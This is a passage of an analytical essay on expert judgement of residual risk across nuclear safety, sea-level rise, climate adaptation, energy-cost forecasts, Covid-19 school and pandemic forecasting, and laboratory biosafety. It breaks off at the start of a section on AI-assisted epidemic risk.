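Analysts combine failure rates for pipes and pumps with rates of human error to estimate a plant's core-damage frequency, the yearly chance that its fuel overheats and is seriously damaged. WASH-1400 put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Many later estimates for individual plants are between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

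The world's commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 years in total and have had three major accidents with melted fuel: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The table shows how surprising this record would be if each estimate had applied to every reactor and accidents were independent.

| Predicted frequency | Accidents expected in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
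|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 32% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.1% |

The record is compatible with the first figure, is hard to reconcile with the second, and rules out the third as an average for the world's reactors. One could argue for a higher or lower count. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, which brings the total to five damaged cores, but one tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so they were not independent events. The table also omits smaller partial meltdowns at several early or unusual reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit.

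Defenders of the estimates object that the comparison pools plants that have little in common. Chernobyl's design was unlike any Western reactor, and its operators had switched off safety systems. Many of the published frequencies cover only faults that start inside the plant, so an accident caused by a tsunami is not evidence against them. The United States, for which WASH-1400 made its estimate, has had one core-melt accident in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. If the estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year was right, the chance of at least one in that time was about 22%. Plants have also changed after every accident, so the record partly reflects safeguards that are no longer in use.

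Each of these points is reasonable, but together they make the estimates very hard to refute. This is part of the case made by John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, whose work on Fukushima describes how experts preserved confidence in reactor risk assessment after the accident. Some argued that the failed assessment had no bearing on others, some that the plant had not followed the rules, and some that the flaws were real but had since been fixed. The second argument is built into NUREG-1829, whose estimates assume that plants follow the rules. A large break at a plant that had skipped its inspections would therefore not count against the estimates.

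In his book *Rational Accidents*, Downer argues more broadly that nobody can show in advance that a complex machine is as reliable as a reactor has to be. Tests are too few and too unlike real service, and calculations depend on judgements about which failures are possible and which are independent. He accepts that airliners have become extraordinarily reliable, but attributes this to decades of flying huge numbers of similar aircraft, learning from crashes, and changing designs cautiously. Reactors are too few and too varied, and their accidents too serious, for the industry to learn in the same way. On this view, nobody can know whether an estimated core-damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 is correct.

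Risk analysts reply that they rarely need the absolute number. They use the calculations to find weak points and compare improvements, and have had successes doing so. WASH-1400 found that small breaks and operator errors contributed more to risk than the giant pipe rupture that had preoccupied designers. Four years later, a stuck valve and confused operators caused the accident at Three Mile Island. Analysts also point out that they build core-damage estimates from the failures of valves, pumps and generators, which happen often enough to measure, rather than from counts of meltdowns.

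The reply is convincing for choosing between two improvements that act on failures of that kind. It is weaker when a regulator uses the result to remove a safeguard, as the NRC considered doing for the largest pipe breaks, because that decision depends on the absolute number. For those breaks, engineers could count cracks and leaks, but the estimate of how likely a cracked pipe was to break came from the panel's judgement in both 2004 and 2025.

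## Climate risk: judgements conditional on warming and adaptation

The nuclear panel had to assume that plants would follow the rules. Climate researchers can avoid a similar assumption about governments by asking how far the seas will rise at a given temperature, rather than how far they will rise if countries cut their emissions.

Climate scientists use "mitigation" only for measures that limit warming, such as replacing coal with wind power, and "adaptation" for measures that limit the harm from a given amount of warming, such as sea walls. A safety engineer would call both mitigations and treat them as successive barriers. Experts have mostly judged the two in separate exercises.

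### Ice sheets at two temperatures

The ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica are the largest source of uncertainty about future sea level. Computer models reproduce their behaviour poorly, and satellites have observed them for only about 25 years. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) draws on the judgements of 22 glaciologists who attended two-day workshops in 2018, 13 of them in Washington and nine near London. They considered two paths for average global temperature, one levelling off in 2100 at 2 °C above the pre-industrial level, in line with the Paris Agreement, and the other at 5 °C, closer to what unchecked growth in emissions would cause.

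For each path, the experts gave a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for snowfall, which adds ice, and for surface melting and the flow of ice into the sea, which remove it. They did this for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica at four dates from 2050 to 2300. They also answered 16 seed questions. In an earlier study of the same kind, one seed question was how much mass Iceland's nine main ice caps had gained or lost in 2009–10. Bamber and colleagues combined the answers with the Classical Model, giving weight to the eight experts whose statistical accuracy was above 0.01.

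| Rise since 2000 | Path to 2 °C | Path to 5 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Ice sheets by 2100, median | 26 cm | 51 cm |
| Ice sheets by 2100, 95th percentile | 81 cm | 178 cm |
| All sources by 2100, median | 69 cm | 111 cm |
| All sources by 2100, 95th percentile | 126 cm | 238 cm |
| Ice sheets by 2200, median | 72 cm | 130 cm |
| Ice sheets by 2200, 95th percentile | 231 cm | 750 cm |

The figures for all sources add estimates from other models, for example of how much seawater expands as it warms.

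The ice sheets' estimated contribution to sea level rise by 2100 is roughly half as large in the cooler scenario as in the warmer one, at both the median and the 95th percentile. The 90% ranges still overlap heavily, at 3 to 81 cm for the cooler scenario and 7 to 178 cm for the warmer one, partly because both estimates share uncertainty about how sensitive the ice is to heat.

Bamber and colleagues also asked how the processes depend on one another, such as how likely surface melting is to exceed its 95th percentile if the flow of ice from Greenland exceeds its own. The answer would be 5% if the two were independent. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* (Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke, 2024) reanalysed the judgements and calculated the chance that the ice sheets add more than two metres to sea level by 2100 on the 5 °C path. The chance was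 1% if the processes were independent and 4.8% with the dependences the experts had described. As with barriers that fail together, the chance of an extreme outcome depends heavily on these dependences, which analysts often do not ask about. However, the experts judged them only for 2100 at 5 °C, and Bamber and colleagues applied them to the 2 °C path as well. If the processes are less closely linked in a cooler world, the 95th percentiles for that path are too high.

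Some experts misread the questions, even though they were unusually precise. One interpreted the three processes differently from the questionnaire and another misunderstood the baseline, so the analysts removed the affected answers. Four experts counted all the ice that flows into the sea, including ice that already displaces seawater and so does not raise sea level. One of the four had a large weight, and the analysts had to correct that expert's figures with a model. They found this problem only because it came up at the second workshop and they then asked all the experts what they had counted.

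The two most heavily weighted experts together held more than half the total weight, but on the 5 °C path one expected the ice sheets to add 79 cm to sea level on average by 2100 and the other 43 cm. Bamber and colleagues report that removing any one seed question hardly changed the combined result, although individual experts' weights had varied widely when Cooke and colleagues set them from only 13 of the 16 questions.

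Researchers have since had language models repeat the exercise, but nobody can yet check the estimates for 2100. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* warns that calibration against known data is hard for processes that nobody has observed, such as the collapse of a large part of Antarctica. A good record on Iceland's ice caps is limited evidence that an expert can judge the risk of such a collapse.

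Experts' estimates have also changed over time. In a similar exercise in 2012, the 95th percentile for about 3.5 °C of warming was 84 cm. On a comparable basis, the 2018 panel gave 73 cm for 2 °C and 170 cm for 5 °C. Research between the two exercises had suggested new ways ice might collapse, which made the experts less certain. An estimate of residual risk can therefore rise even when neither the mitigation nor the danger has changed.

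### What fixing the temperature removes from the question

Bamber and colleagues fixed temperatures rather than emissions so that the experts would not have to judge climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet warms for a given increase in carbon dioxide. The experts also did not have to judge whether governments will adopt climate policies, whether people will comply, or whether the policies will cut emissions. Glaciologists have no special knowledge of most of these things. The experts still had to judge how much faster the poles will warm than the rest of the planet, and how the ice will respond.

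The figures for 2 °C are therefore not the residual risk under the Paris Agreement, because the agreement may fail to hold warming to 2 °C. Suppose a policy raises the chance of the 2 °C path from 20% to 60%, and the world otherwise follows the 5 °C path. The chance that the ice sheets add more than 81 cm by 2100 is 5% on the cooler path and, judging from the published percentiles, roughly 30% on the hotter one. The risk without the policy is

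0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30% = 25%

and the risk with it is

0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15%

A reader who took the 5% as the residual risk under the policy would understate that risk by a factor of three. The glaciologists supply the 5% and the 30%, but economists and political scientists have to supply the 20% and the 60%, which may well be harder to judge.

Specifying the temperature also reduces the problem of measures that governments adopt because they are worried. How fast ice melts depends on the temperature around it and hardly at all on what caused that temperature. Some of the problem remains, since governments might hold warming to 2 °C because the ice had begun to collapse.

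### Risk levels with and without adaptation

A one-metre rise in sea level does much less harm behind a good sea wall. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has asked its authors to judge risks at different levels of adaptation as well as warming. Its Fifth Assessment Report of 2014 included tables of key risks for each region, with risk levels for the end of the century at 2 °C and 4 °C of warming. At each temperature, a risk had one level if adaptation continued as at present and another for a hypothetical, highly adapted state. The levels ran from very low to very high and were not probabilities.

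The IPCC's best-known risk diagrams are its "burning embers", vertical bars that change colour as warming increases. The first, published in 2001, covered five broad "reasons for concern", such as extreme weather. The Sixth Assessment, which ended in 2023, applied them to many specific risks. *Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)* (Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues, 2025) collects all the embers in one database and explains their scale.

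| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Undetectable (white) | No impacts that scientists can detect and attribute to climate change |
| Moderate (yellow) | Impacts that they can detect and attribute with at least medium confidence |
| High (red) | Severe and widespread impacts |
| Very high (purple) | Very high risk of severe impacts that are irreversible or come from persistent hazards, with limited ability to adapt |

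These levels aren't probabilities either, so dividing one by another doesn't give the share of a risk that remains after adaptation. The step from undetectable to moderate depends on the evidence as well as the harm. A risk also counts as "very high" only if the ability to adapt is limited, so an author who rates a risk without extra adaptation must still consider how much adaptation would be possible. This mixes the two judgements, much as auditors mix inherent and control risk.

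To build an ember, a group of authors reviews the literature. Each author then judges the warming at which the risk starts to move from one level to the next and the warming at which it has fully moved. The authors share their answers, discuss them and judge again, usually over several rounds. They then agree on a range for each transition and rate their confidence in it. The process resembles Delphi and does not include a test on seed questions.

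The database holds 147 embers for 112 specific risks, but authors judged only 29 of these risks at two or more levels of adaptation. Without high adaptation, half of the embers rise from moderate to high risk between 1.5 °C and about 2–2.3 °C of warming. For risks to people and their economies, Marbaix and colleagues find that high adaptation lowers the typical level at 2 °C from high to moderate. The typical transition to high risk then starts at about 0.5 °C more warming and ends at about 1 °C more.

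That comparison is probably weaker evidence about adaptation than it seems. The embers without high adaptation include many risks that nobody judged with it. If authors tended to consider high adaptation where they expected it to work, the difference between the two groups exaggerates what it would do for the other risks. About half of the high-adaptation embers also stop at 2 or 3 °C of warming, so they don't show how well adaptation would work in a much hotter world. When IPCC authors reassessed the five reasons for concern between the Fifth and Sixth Assessments, new evidence moved several transitions by roughly 1 °C, at least as much as the apparent benefit of high adaptation.

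Judging several levels of adaptation can still be informative. A 2018 IPCC report counted only the adjustments that people make on their own, and its ratings of the risk of illness and death from heat ran from a little above moderate to high between 1.5 and 2.5 °C of warming. The Sixth Assessment considered three adaptation scenarios for the same risks, and its ratings ran from moderate to very high, covering both better and worse outcomes than the single set of ratings had.

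### What counts as high adaptation

Marbaix and colleagues write that the IPCC has no agreed definition of adaptation levels. In the Europe chapter of the Sixth Assessment, authors rated the effectiveness of individual measures as low, medium or high, and then judged how far combinations of them could reduce each risk. Other authors used standard scenarios of how societies might develop. They equated high adaptation with SSP1, in which governments work well and population growth is low, and contrasted it with SSP3, in which economic growth is slow and inequality is high.

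A difference in risk between those two scenarios reflects more than adaptation. Suppose 100 million people live on flood plains in the poorer, more unequal world and 60 million in the well-governed one, and that sea walls protect half of them in either. The number at risk falls by 70%, from 100 million in the first world without walls to 30 million in the second with them, but the walls only halve the number in either world. "High adaptation" could also mean either a large effort or a good result. These can differ, since a society with few people in harm's way may reach a low risk with little effort, while one with many may remain in danger despite a huge effort.

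The IPCC's 2019 report on the ocean was more explicit about adaptation on coasts. It compared today's efforts with a "maximum potential response", in which societies carry out measures to their full extent and face minimal financial, social and political barriers. This describes what adaptation could achieve at best. To estimate the risk under a real coastal plan, a regulator would have to allow for the chance that sea walls go unfunded or residents refuse to move.

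Magnan, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Sea level rise risks and societal adaptation benefits in low-lying coastal areas*, compared two levels of warming and two of adaptation for four kinds of settlement: towns on atolls, Arctic communities, large farming deltas in the tropics, and cities with ample resources. They concluded that adaptation would greatly help to keep most low-lying settlements habitable this century, at least until the sea reaches the median level projected under very high emissions. But they also expect places around the world to reach the limits of adaptation before 2100, so even ambitious adaptation could not make up for a failure to cut emissions. The benefit of adaptation therefore depends on how far emissions are cut, and an analyst who multiplied one average risk reduction for emission cuts by another for adaptation would miss this.

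The IPCC's ratings for the same four kinds of coast, which IPCC (2024) provides as data, combine flooding, erosion and salinisation into a single level. A sea wall may stop floods while salt water still seeps into wells and fields, and the combined level does not show which harms remain.

Measures to limit warming can also create risks. A 2019 IPCC report on land includes embers for the risks that crops grown for fuel pose to food supplies, water supplies and ecosystems. These embers plot risk against the area planted instead of temperature. Marbaix and colleagues found no other embers for risks created by responses to climate change.

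### Whether readers can trace the judgements

In *Burning Embers*, Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues review two decades of criticism of the diagrams. They took part in many of the assessments behind them. Early reports did not explain how their authors decided where one risk level ended and the next began. One critic called the IPCC's use of expert judgement "application dependent, controversial and implemented differently across chapters and reports". Others wanted the IPCC to publish the full range of its authors' judgements, including disagreements. Only two of the 19 authors who reassessed the reasons for concern in 2007 had worked on the 2001 chapter, so a changed rating could reflect new evidence or different judges.

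Up to the Fifth Assessment, the embers included adaptation only to the extent that the underlying studies did. Zommers and colleagues explain that there was too little research to rate risks separately for different levels of adaptation. Each of those embers therefore shows the risk that remains after unspecified adaptation measures.

The IPCC has since introduced formal elicitation protocols, and it has published the temperatures behind the diagrams since 2018. The reasons for the judgements are harder to find, and according to Marbaix and colleagues, some can't be found without a record of the original discussions. The chapter on Central and South America included embers in a draft but later dropped them, citing difficulties with the elicitation method. Unlike the nuclear panellists, who could see where their colleagues' assumptions differed, readers of an ember for "high adaptation" often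 can't tell whether the experts behind it were assuming the same sea walls.

### Forecasts of energy costs

Researchers can check forecasts of the cost of limiting warming, unlike judgements about a world 2 °C or 5 °C warmer. In 2015 Ryan Wiser and his colleagues asked wind-power experts to estimate the future cost of electricity from a typical project, averaged over the project's lifetime. The experts gave a median estimate and a low one, which they thought the actual cost had only a 10% chance of falling below.

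Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021), in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, compared the answers with what happened. Between 2014 and 2019, costs fell by 28–36% on land and 28–49% at sea. Both declines were much larger than the median expert had expected even in the low case. Cheap credit and steel, which experts had been told to ignore, explain only a small part of the error for wind on land. Competitive auctions pushed prices down, and turbines grew faster than expected. In the first five of the 16 years to 2030, typical turbine capacity grew by nearly half the amount experts had predicted for the whole period.

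A single miss of a 10% case would not be remarkable, and costs on land and at sea share causes. But *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) found errors in the same direction when it compared forecasts for six energy technologies with the costs observed in 2019. Every forecasting method underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies. Simple models, in which costs fall with time or with the amount installed, came closer than the experts did. The experts' ranges for 2030 were also generally narrower than the models'.

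Wiser and colleagues see no reason to think that experts do worse than other methods on wind power. Each doubling of global onshore wind capacity cut costs two to four times as much as it had in the past, so a model based on past trends would have underestimated the decline too. Some studies had shown offshore costs rising until 2014. Extrapolating that trend would have given further increases, whereas the experts at least predicted a fall. Meng and colleagues pooled six technologies, so their finding and this one can both be right.

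The experts who came closest in 2015 had given lower costs and a wider gap between their median and low cases. It made no detectable difference whether they worked for companies, universities or governments. Social pressure may explain some of the caution. Energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in costs in ten years, even though solar power costs have fallen that fast.

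Experts who underrate such progress may overstate the risk that remains, because expensive wind power makes it seem less likely that countries will replace coal. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* notes that decision makers who rely on these forecasts may overestimate the cost of limiting climate change. In the earlier example, suppose analysts gave the policy a 60% chance of reaching the 2 °C path because they expected wind power to stay expensive, and the correct figure was 75%. The residual risk would then be

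0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 30% ≈ 11%

instead of 15%. The glaciologists' figures would not change at all, because they apply to fixed temperatures. Cheap wind power would also help without the policy. If it raised the chance of the cooler path in that case from 20% to 40%, the inherent risk would fall from 25% to 20%. The share of the risk that remains with the policy would hardly change, from 60% to about 56%, so the error would affect the absolute risks more than the comparison between them.

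The error in the final risk estimate may be smaller than the error in the cost estimate, since price is only one influence on how much wind power a country builds. Quartz reports that renewable energy costs have fallen faster than expected, but adoption has lagged behind forecasts, partly because of politics and opposition from established energy companies. An expert who was too pessimistic about costs and too optimistic about adoption could have predicted emissions quite accurately.

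Experts can also overrate a technology. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, for example, underestimated the cost of green hydrogen. Lowering every cost forecast would have made the wind forecasts more accurate but the hydrogen forecasts less accurate.

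## Pandemic control: judgements made before and after measures

When English primary schools partly reopened in June 2020, their senior staff had worked both with and without precautions against Covid-19. They were therefore better placed to judge the remaining risk than the climate experts, who had to imagine sea walls that nobody had built.

### Contacts in primary schools

English schools closed to most pupils on 23 March 2020, and on 1 June the government invited back the youngest children and the final year group. Sparks, Aspinall and colleagues (2021), in *A novel approach for evaluating contact patterns and risk mitigation strategies*, asked school staff how many people a typical child or adult came close to on a normal day before the pandemic and on a "new normal" day. Epidemiologists need such figures to model the spread of infection, but surveys seldom include young children.

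The researchers recruited 34 volunteers, mostly head teachers and other senior staff, through the Royal Society's network of schools. Because lockdown prevented a workshop, the volunteers answered by email after an online briefing, and the researchers interviewed six of them. The researchers defined a contact as a face-to-face conversation within one metre lasting at least five minutes.

Twenty-seven volunteers answered all seven seed questions, and the analysts weighted them with the Classical Model. Their statistical accuracy ranged from about four in a billion to 0.18, and only three passed the test at the 5% level. Those three received about 60% of the experts' weight. The weighted combination scored 0.53, higher than any individual's score. Scores based on seven seed questions are rough, however.

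| Group | Daily contacts before | Daily contacts after reopening | Published reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursery to Year 1 pupils | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| Year 2 to Year 6 pupils | 18 | 7 | 62% |
| Teachers and teaching assistants | 25 | 10 | 60% |
| Other staff | 11 | 4 | 64% |
| Adults, counting only other adults | 12 | 3 | 80% |

The published summary describes the last row as contacts between teaching and non-teaching staff, though the question covered an adult's contacts with any other adult in the school. The 53% reduction given for the youngest pupils is probably a mistake, because a fall from 15 to 8 is a reduction of 47% and rounding cannot explain the difference. The share of contacts that remained was 53%.

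The estimates for normal times agree fairly well with other evidence. The most widely used contact survey found about 15 contacts a day for children aged five to nine. Sensors in four American schools recorded 26 to 38, but they could register people up to three metres apart. Sparks and colleagues had no comparable measurements from the reopened schools, so the "after" figures rely on the staff's estimates alone.

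The staff were describing measures they were already running, which is much easier than predicting the effect of a measure nobody has tried. They had also designed many of those measures, which gave them some reason to think well of them. Their combined median estimate of how closely a typical school followed the guidelines was 95%. The researchers promised confidentiality so that nobody would feel bound to give the official view, but confidentiality doesn't stop people from overrating their own work.

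The reductions in the table are the joint effect of precautions and low attendance. Only some year groups could return and many parents kept their children at home, so typically 15–20% of pupils were present. Schools could therefore teach in separate "bubbles" averaging 11 to 13 children, instead of classes of about 30.

The researchers asked 18 of the staff how many contacts children would have once they had all returned in September. Eight expected a level halfway between June's and normal, six expected it to be at or nearer the June level, and four expected it to be nearer normal. For pupils in Years 2 to 6, halfway would be 12.5 contacts a day, which is about 30% below normal, compared with 60% below in June. A government that assumed the precautions would still reduce contacts by 60% in September would have overestimated their effect.

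The staff also forecast attendance, which could be checked against the outcome. Before the reopening, their combined median for pupils on 1 June was 34.5%, and the national figure was 34.4%, though some of them had already surveyed parents. Their forecast for teachers was less accurate, at 50% when the national figure was 40%.

### From contacts to infections

Risk also depends on how many infected people come to school and how easily each contact passes the virus on. Some people catch the virus without close contact, because it can drift across a badly ventilated room.

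*Pupils returning to primary schools in England during 2020* (Aspinall, Sparks and colleagues, 2021) estimated how many schools would have at least one infected person present on a given day. The model combined attendance, the share of adults infected (about 1 in 1,700 in early June) and evidence that children were about 2.3 times less susceptible than adults.

| Situation | Schools with an infected person, out of 16,769 | 90% range |
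|---|---|---|
| Partial return in June | 460 | 178–924 |
| Full return in September, infection rate as in June | 1,635 | 612–3,310 |
| Full return, four times the June rate | 5,255 | 2,131–9,743 |
| Full return, a quarter of the June rate | 437 | 162–900 |

These figures still describe only the presence of infected people. The model did not include transmission, so it did not use the contact estimates. Combining the two gives a rough estimate of the change in transmission. If the infection rate stayed the same, a full return would multiply the number of schools with an infected person by about 3.6. If older pupils' contacts also rose from 7 to 12.5 a day, and each contact carried the same risk, transmission among them would increase about sixfold. Based on the contact figures alone, it would less than double.

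Official reports from 18 May to 31 July recorded 116 positive cases among school incidents, far fewer than the model implied. Aspinall and colleagues suggest that precautions and undetected infections both contributed to the gap. Undetected infections or an error in the model seem more likely than precautions to explain most of it, because precautions inside a school do not stop a child infected at home from coming in.

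The September return gave a better test. From official counts in October, Aspinall and colleagues inferred that roughly 3,000 primary schools had pupils isolating in late September, a number between two of their scenario estimates. They then reran the model with the infection rates that surveys had since measured. The model did worse with these better inputs, estimating 5,198 schools with a 90% range that started at 3,801. They conclude that two of the original errors had probably partly cancelled out. The count of 3,000 is a weak check on the model, because it covers schools with pupils isolating rather than schools with an infected person in them.

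### Forecasts in the spring of 2020

In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public to predict the state of the pandemic at the end of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, 2021). The experts, recruited through social media, were mainly statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists. Everyone gave a best guess and then a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the truth.

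| At the end of 2020 | Experts' median | Public's median | Outcome | Experts whose range held it | Public whose range held it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 4 million | 250,000 | 6.4 million | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 50 | 4.6 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 | 57% | 20% |

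The experts were far more accurate than the public but still badly overconfident. Anchoring may explain part of the overconfidence, since everyone gave their best guess first. The four questions are also not fully independent, because the last three outcomes all depend on one research group's estimate of the fatality rate.

The questions also did not specify what the government would do, so the experts forecast the residual risk under whatever measures they had in mind. Someone who predicted 30,000 deaths may have underestimated the virus or expected stricter controls, and we cannot tell which from the answer.

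In *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, McAndrew and Reich (2022) surveyed a more specialised panel of 41 American infectious disease modellers. They ran 13 weekly surveys from February to May 2020, with about 19 experts answering each time, and averaged the experts' probability distributions with equal weights. The combined 90% ranges for the number of confirmed cases at the end of each week contained the true figure all 13 times. McAndrew and Reich suspect that the ranges were too wide, although a perfectly calibrated panel would get 13 out of 13 about a quarter of the time if the weeks were independent.

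The individual modellers did much worse. Recchia and colleagues found that, in the forecasts for 29 March that the panel released at the time, 15 of the 18 modellers gave a highest figure below the actual number of cases. Even the combined 80% range, 10,500 to 81,500, fell well short of the 139,061 cases. An 80% range is narrower than a 90% one, and the modellers had given smallest, most likely and largest values, which analysts can turn into distributions in more than one way. The panel's good record therefore depends partly on the choice of range and considerably on pooling the forecasts.

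Weighting the modellers by past performance did not significantly improve the forecasts, because no modeller was consistently better than the others from one survey to the next. That differs from most Classical Model panels.

### With and without reopening

The same panel also judged a mitigation directly. Three states had begun to relax their restrictions, and the modellers forecast each state's daily cases three to five weeks ahead, both if it relaxed them further and if it did not. The table gives the combined medians with their 80% ranges. The last column is calculated from the forecast errors that McAndrew and Reich report.

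| State | If restrictions loosened | If they did not | Actual daily cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 1,044 (580–2,292) | 487 (273–1,156) | about 600 |
| Texas | 1,358 (734–2,732) | 825 (231–1,608) | about 1,800 |
| Washington | 554 (263–1,053) | 332 (158–644) | about 315 |

The modellers thus expected holding back to leave between 47% and 61% of the cases. For each state, McAndrew and Reich picked the scenario closer to what the government did. They found that its forecast was more accurate than the other scenario's, with errors of 18%, 23% and 5%.

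This support is weaker than it appears. Texas did reopen its shops, but the choice of scenario for the other two states is debatable. McAndrew and Reich counted Georgia as not having loosened because it extended its stay-at-home order for people at high risk, although the state was already reopening businesses. If Georgia is counted as having loosened, the error is 75%. Washington reopened 25 of its 39 counties, which matches neither scenario. The outcomes in Georgia and Washington also fell within the ranges for both scenarios, so they could hardly have counted against either forecast. Each state followed only one path, so nobody can check the predicted difference between the two scenarios, which is the usual problem with conditional forecasts.

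### Scoring only the scenarios that came close

Models can also make such forecasts. According to *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, three earlier studies compared human forecasts with those of models. People tended to predict cases better, but in the two Covid-19 studies the combined models predicted deaths better.

The largest attempt to project the pandemic under stated measures was the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which published 14 rounds of model projections from February 2021 to November 2022. Four to nine research teams contributed to each round. Most rounds had four scenarios that combined two assumptions, such as high or low vaccine uptake and strict or relaxed social distancing. Every team ran its own model on every scenario, and the hub averaged the resulting distributions after trimming the extremes. People chose the assumptions and built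 the models, but the projections are model output and not a direct measure of how well experts judge risk. The hub is relevant here for how its members scored projections whose conditions never came exactly true.

Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, started from the fact that a projection can miss for two reasons. The model may be wrong, or the world may have departed from the scenario. To isolate the first, they proceeded in steps:

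1. They dropped all the weeks after a variant that the scenarios had not anticipated made up half of American infections. This removed 79 of 400 weeks.
2. For the remaining weeks, they compared each scenario with data on vaccination and on the properties of known variants, and kept the closest one. Where the data could not separate two scenarios, they kept both with equal weight.
3. They scored the projections for these "plausible scenario-weeks", which were 31% of the total.

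The combined forecast's 95% ranges contained the outcome 79% of the time for cases, 80% for hospital admissions and 78% for deaths, while the typical single model's ranges did so only 40–42% of the time. The combined forecast clearly beat a forecast of no change, but it did worse than forecasts made four weeks ahead, which usually had more recent data. It identified only 24% of the periods in which the numbers rose.

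Unanticipated variants invalidated the assumptions of seven of the 14 rounds, after 22 weeks on average. Projections could also be wrong when their assumptions were sound. Two rounds gave a range for the Delta variant's transmissibility that agrees with most later estimates, yet missed the timing and size of the Delta wave, perhaps because vaccine protection faded faster than expected and people changed their behaviour. If the models were good and the selection was right, the chosen scenarios should have had the best scores. They did in 57% of comparisons, so some projections from the other scenarios were accurate even though their assumptions were wrong.

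This evaluation provides limited evidence about mitigations for two reasons. Howerton and colleagues found no data good enough to check the assumptions about distancing and similar measures, so they treated all scenarios for those measures as equally realistic. They also did not score the projected difference between scenarios with and without an intervention, which they acknowledge is what matters for deciding whether to adopt it. For example, a model might project 10,000 deaths with a vaccination campaign and 20,000 without. If the campaign goes ahead and 10,000 people die, the first projection was right, but the campaign may have saved 10,000 lives or only 1,000, because we can't observe how many people would have died without it.

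Howerton and colleagues suggest that modellers could rerun old projections with corrected assumptions, as Aspinall and colleagues did for schools. Experts cannot redo their judgements in this way because they cannot forget what happened. A panel would have to give judgements for several scenarios in advance, and the analysts would have to fix the rule for choosing the closest one before they saw the outcome. Otherwise the choice would be very open to dispute, as the example of the three American states shows.

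### Containment in laboratories

In a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens, the mitigations are containment measures such as filtered air, protective clothing and alarms. In 2014 the US government paused funding for some "gain-of-function" research on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Gain-of-function experiments can make a virus more harmful or more contagious. The National Institutes of Health hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits of this research.

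The firm concluded that human error is the main source of accident risk. Ritterson and Casagrande, who worked on the assessment, give three reasons in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017). Most accidents start with a person's mistake, such as a spill or a needle injury. People also fail more often than equipment. In the firm's scenarios for an airborne release, the median chance that an exhaust fan fails was about 30 times lower than the chance that someone responds wrongly to the alarm that follows. Finally, mistakes after an exposure make the consequences worse, for example when an infected worker goes home without reporting the exposure.

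Earlier assessments had focused mostly on machinery. Some left out human error, and one used the same error rate for every kind of mistake. Suppose, for example, that a fan fails in 1 in 1,000 experiments and staff mishandle the alarm 3 times in 100. The chance of a release by this route is then 3 in 100,000 per experiment. An analyst who assumed a flat human error rate of 1 in 1,000 would estimate 1 in a million, which is 30 times too low.

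Gryphon had little evidence for the human error rates it used. Ritterson and Casagrande found only one source that measured human error directly in their field, a study of animal bites to veterinary technicians. They otherwise borrowed rates for similar mistakes from other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power. They had to judge which mistakes were similar, and they couldn't test that judgement against accident records because the United States had no comprehensive system for recording laboratory accidents. Apparently nobody knew how many high-containment laboratories were operating, either.

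The National Institutes of Health had asked for the absolute risk of an accident, but because of the missing data, the firm provided a relative risk instead. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) describes the aim as measuring how risk changes when scientists work on modified strains instead of natural ones. Suppose a modified virus is twice as likely as the natural one to start an epidemic once it escapes. If both escape equally often, work on the modified virus is twice as risky, whether an escape happens every 100 years or every 10,000. The borrowed error rates cancel out in this comparison, unless staff are more careful with the modified strain or handle it differently.

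This ratio compares two hazards behind the same barriers, so it does not measure the share of risk that containment leaves, R(M)/R(0). It also cannot show whether the risk is acceptable, because a doubled risk may be negligible or intolerable, depending on the baseline. Ritterson and Casagrande concede that without absolute figures the policy debate kept returning to how much risk was acceptable.

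They propose a national register of accidents and near misses, modelled on the one American aviation set up after a crash near Washington killed 92 people in 1974. Another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same accident weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached the rest of the industry. The register would also supply seed questions for panels on laboratory safety, because spills and missed alarms are common enough to count. Analysts would still have to judge how often a spill leads to an epidemic, as nuclear engineers judge how often a cracked pipe breaks.

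## AI and engineered epidemics: estimates with and without safeguards

No known epidemic has been started deliberately, with or without advice from a language model, and records of laboratory accidents would be little help in estimating the risk of one. Estimates therefore have to come from judgement. Two large surveys have asked experts to estimate such risks with and without safeguards. Only one specified the safeguards, so experts in the other had to imagine them.

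### Estimates for named safeguards

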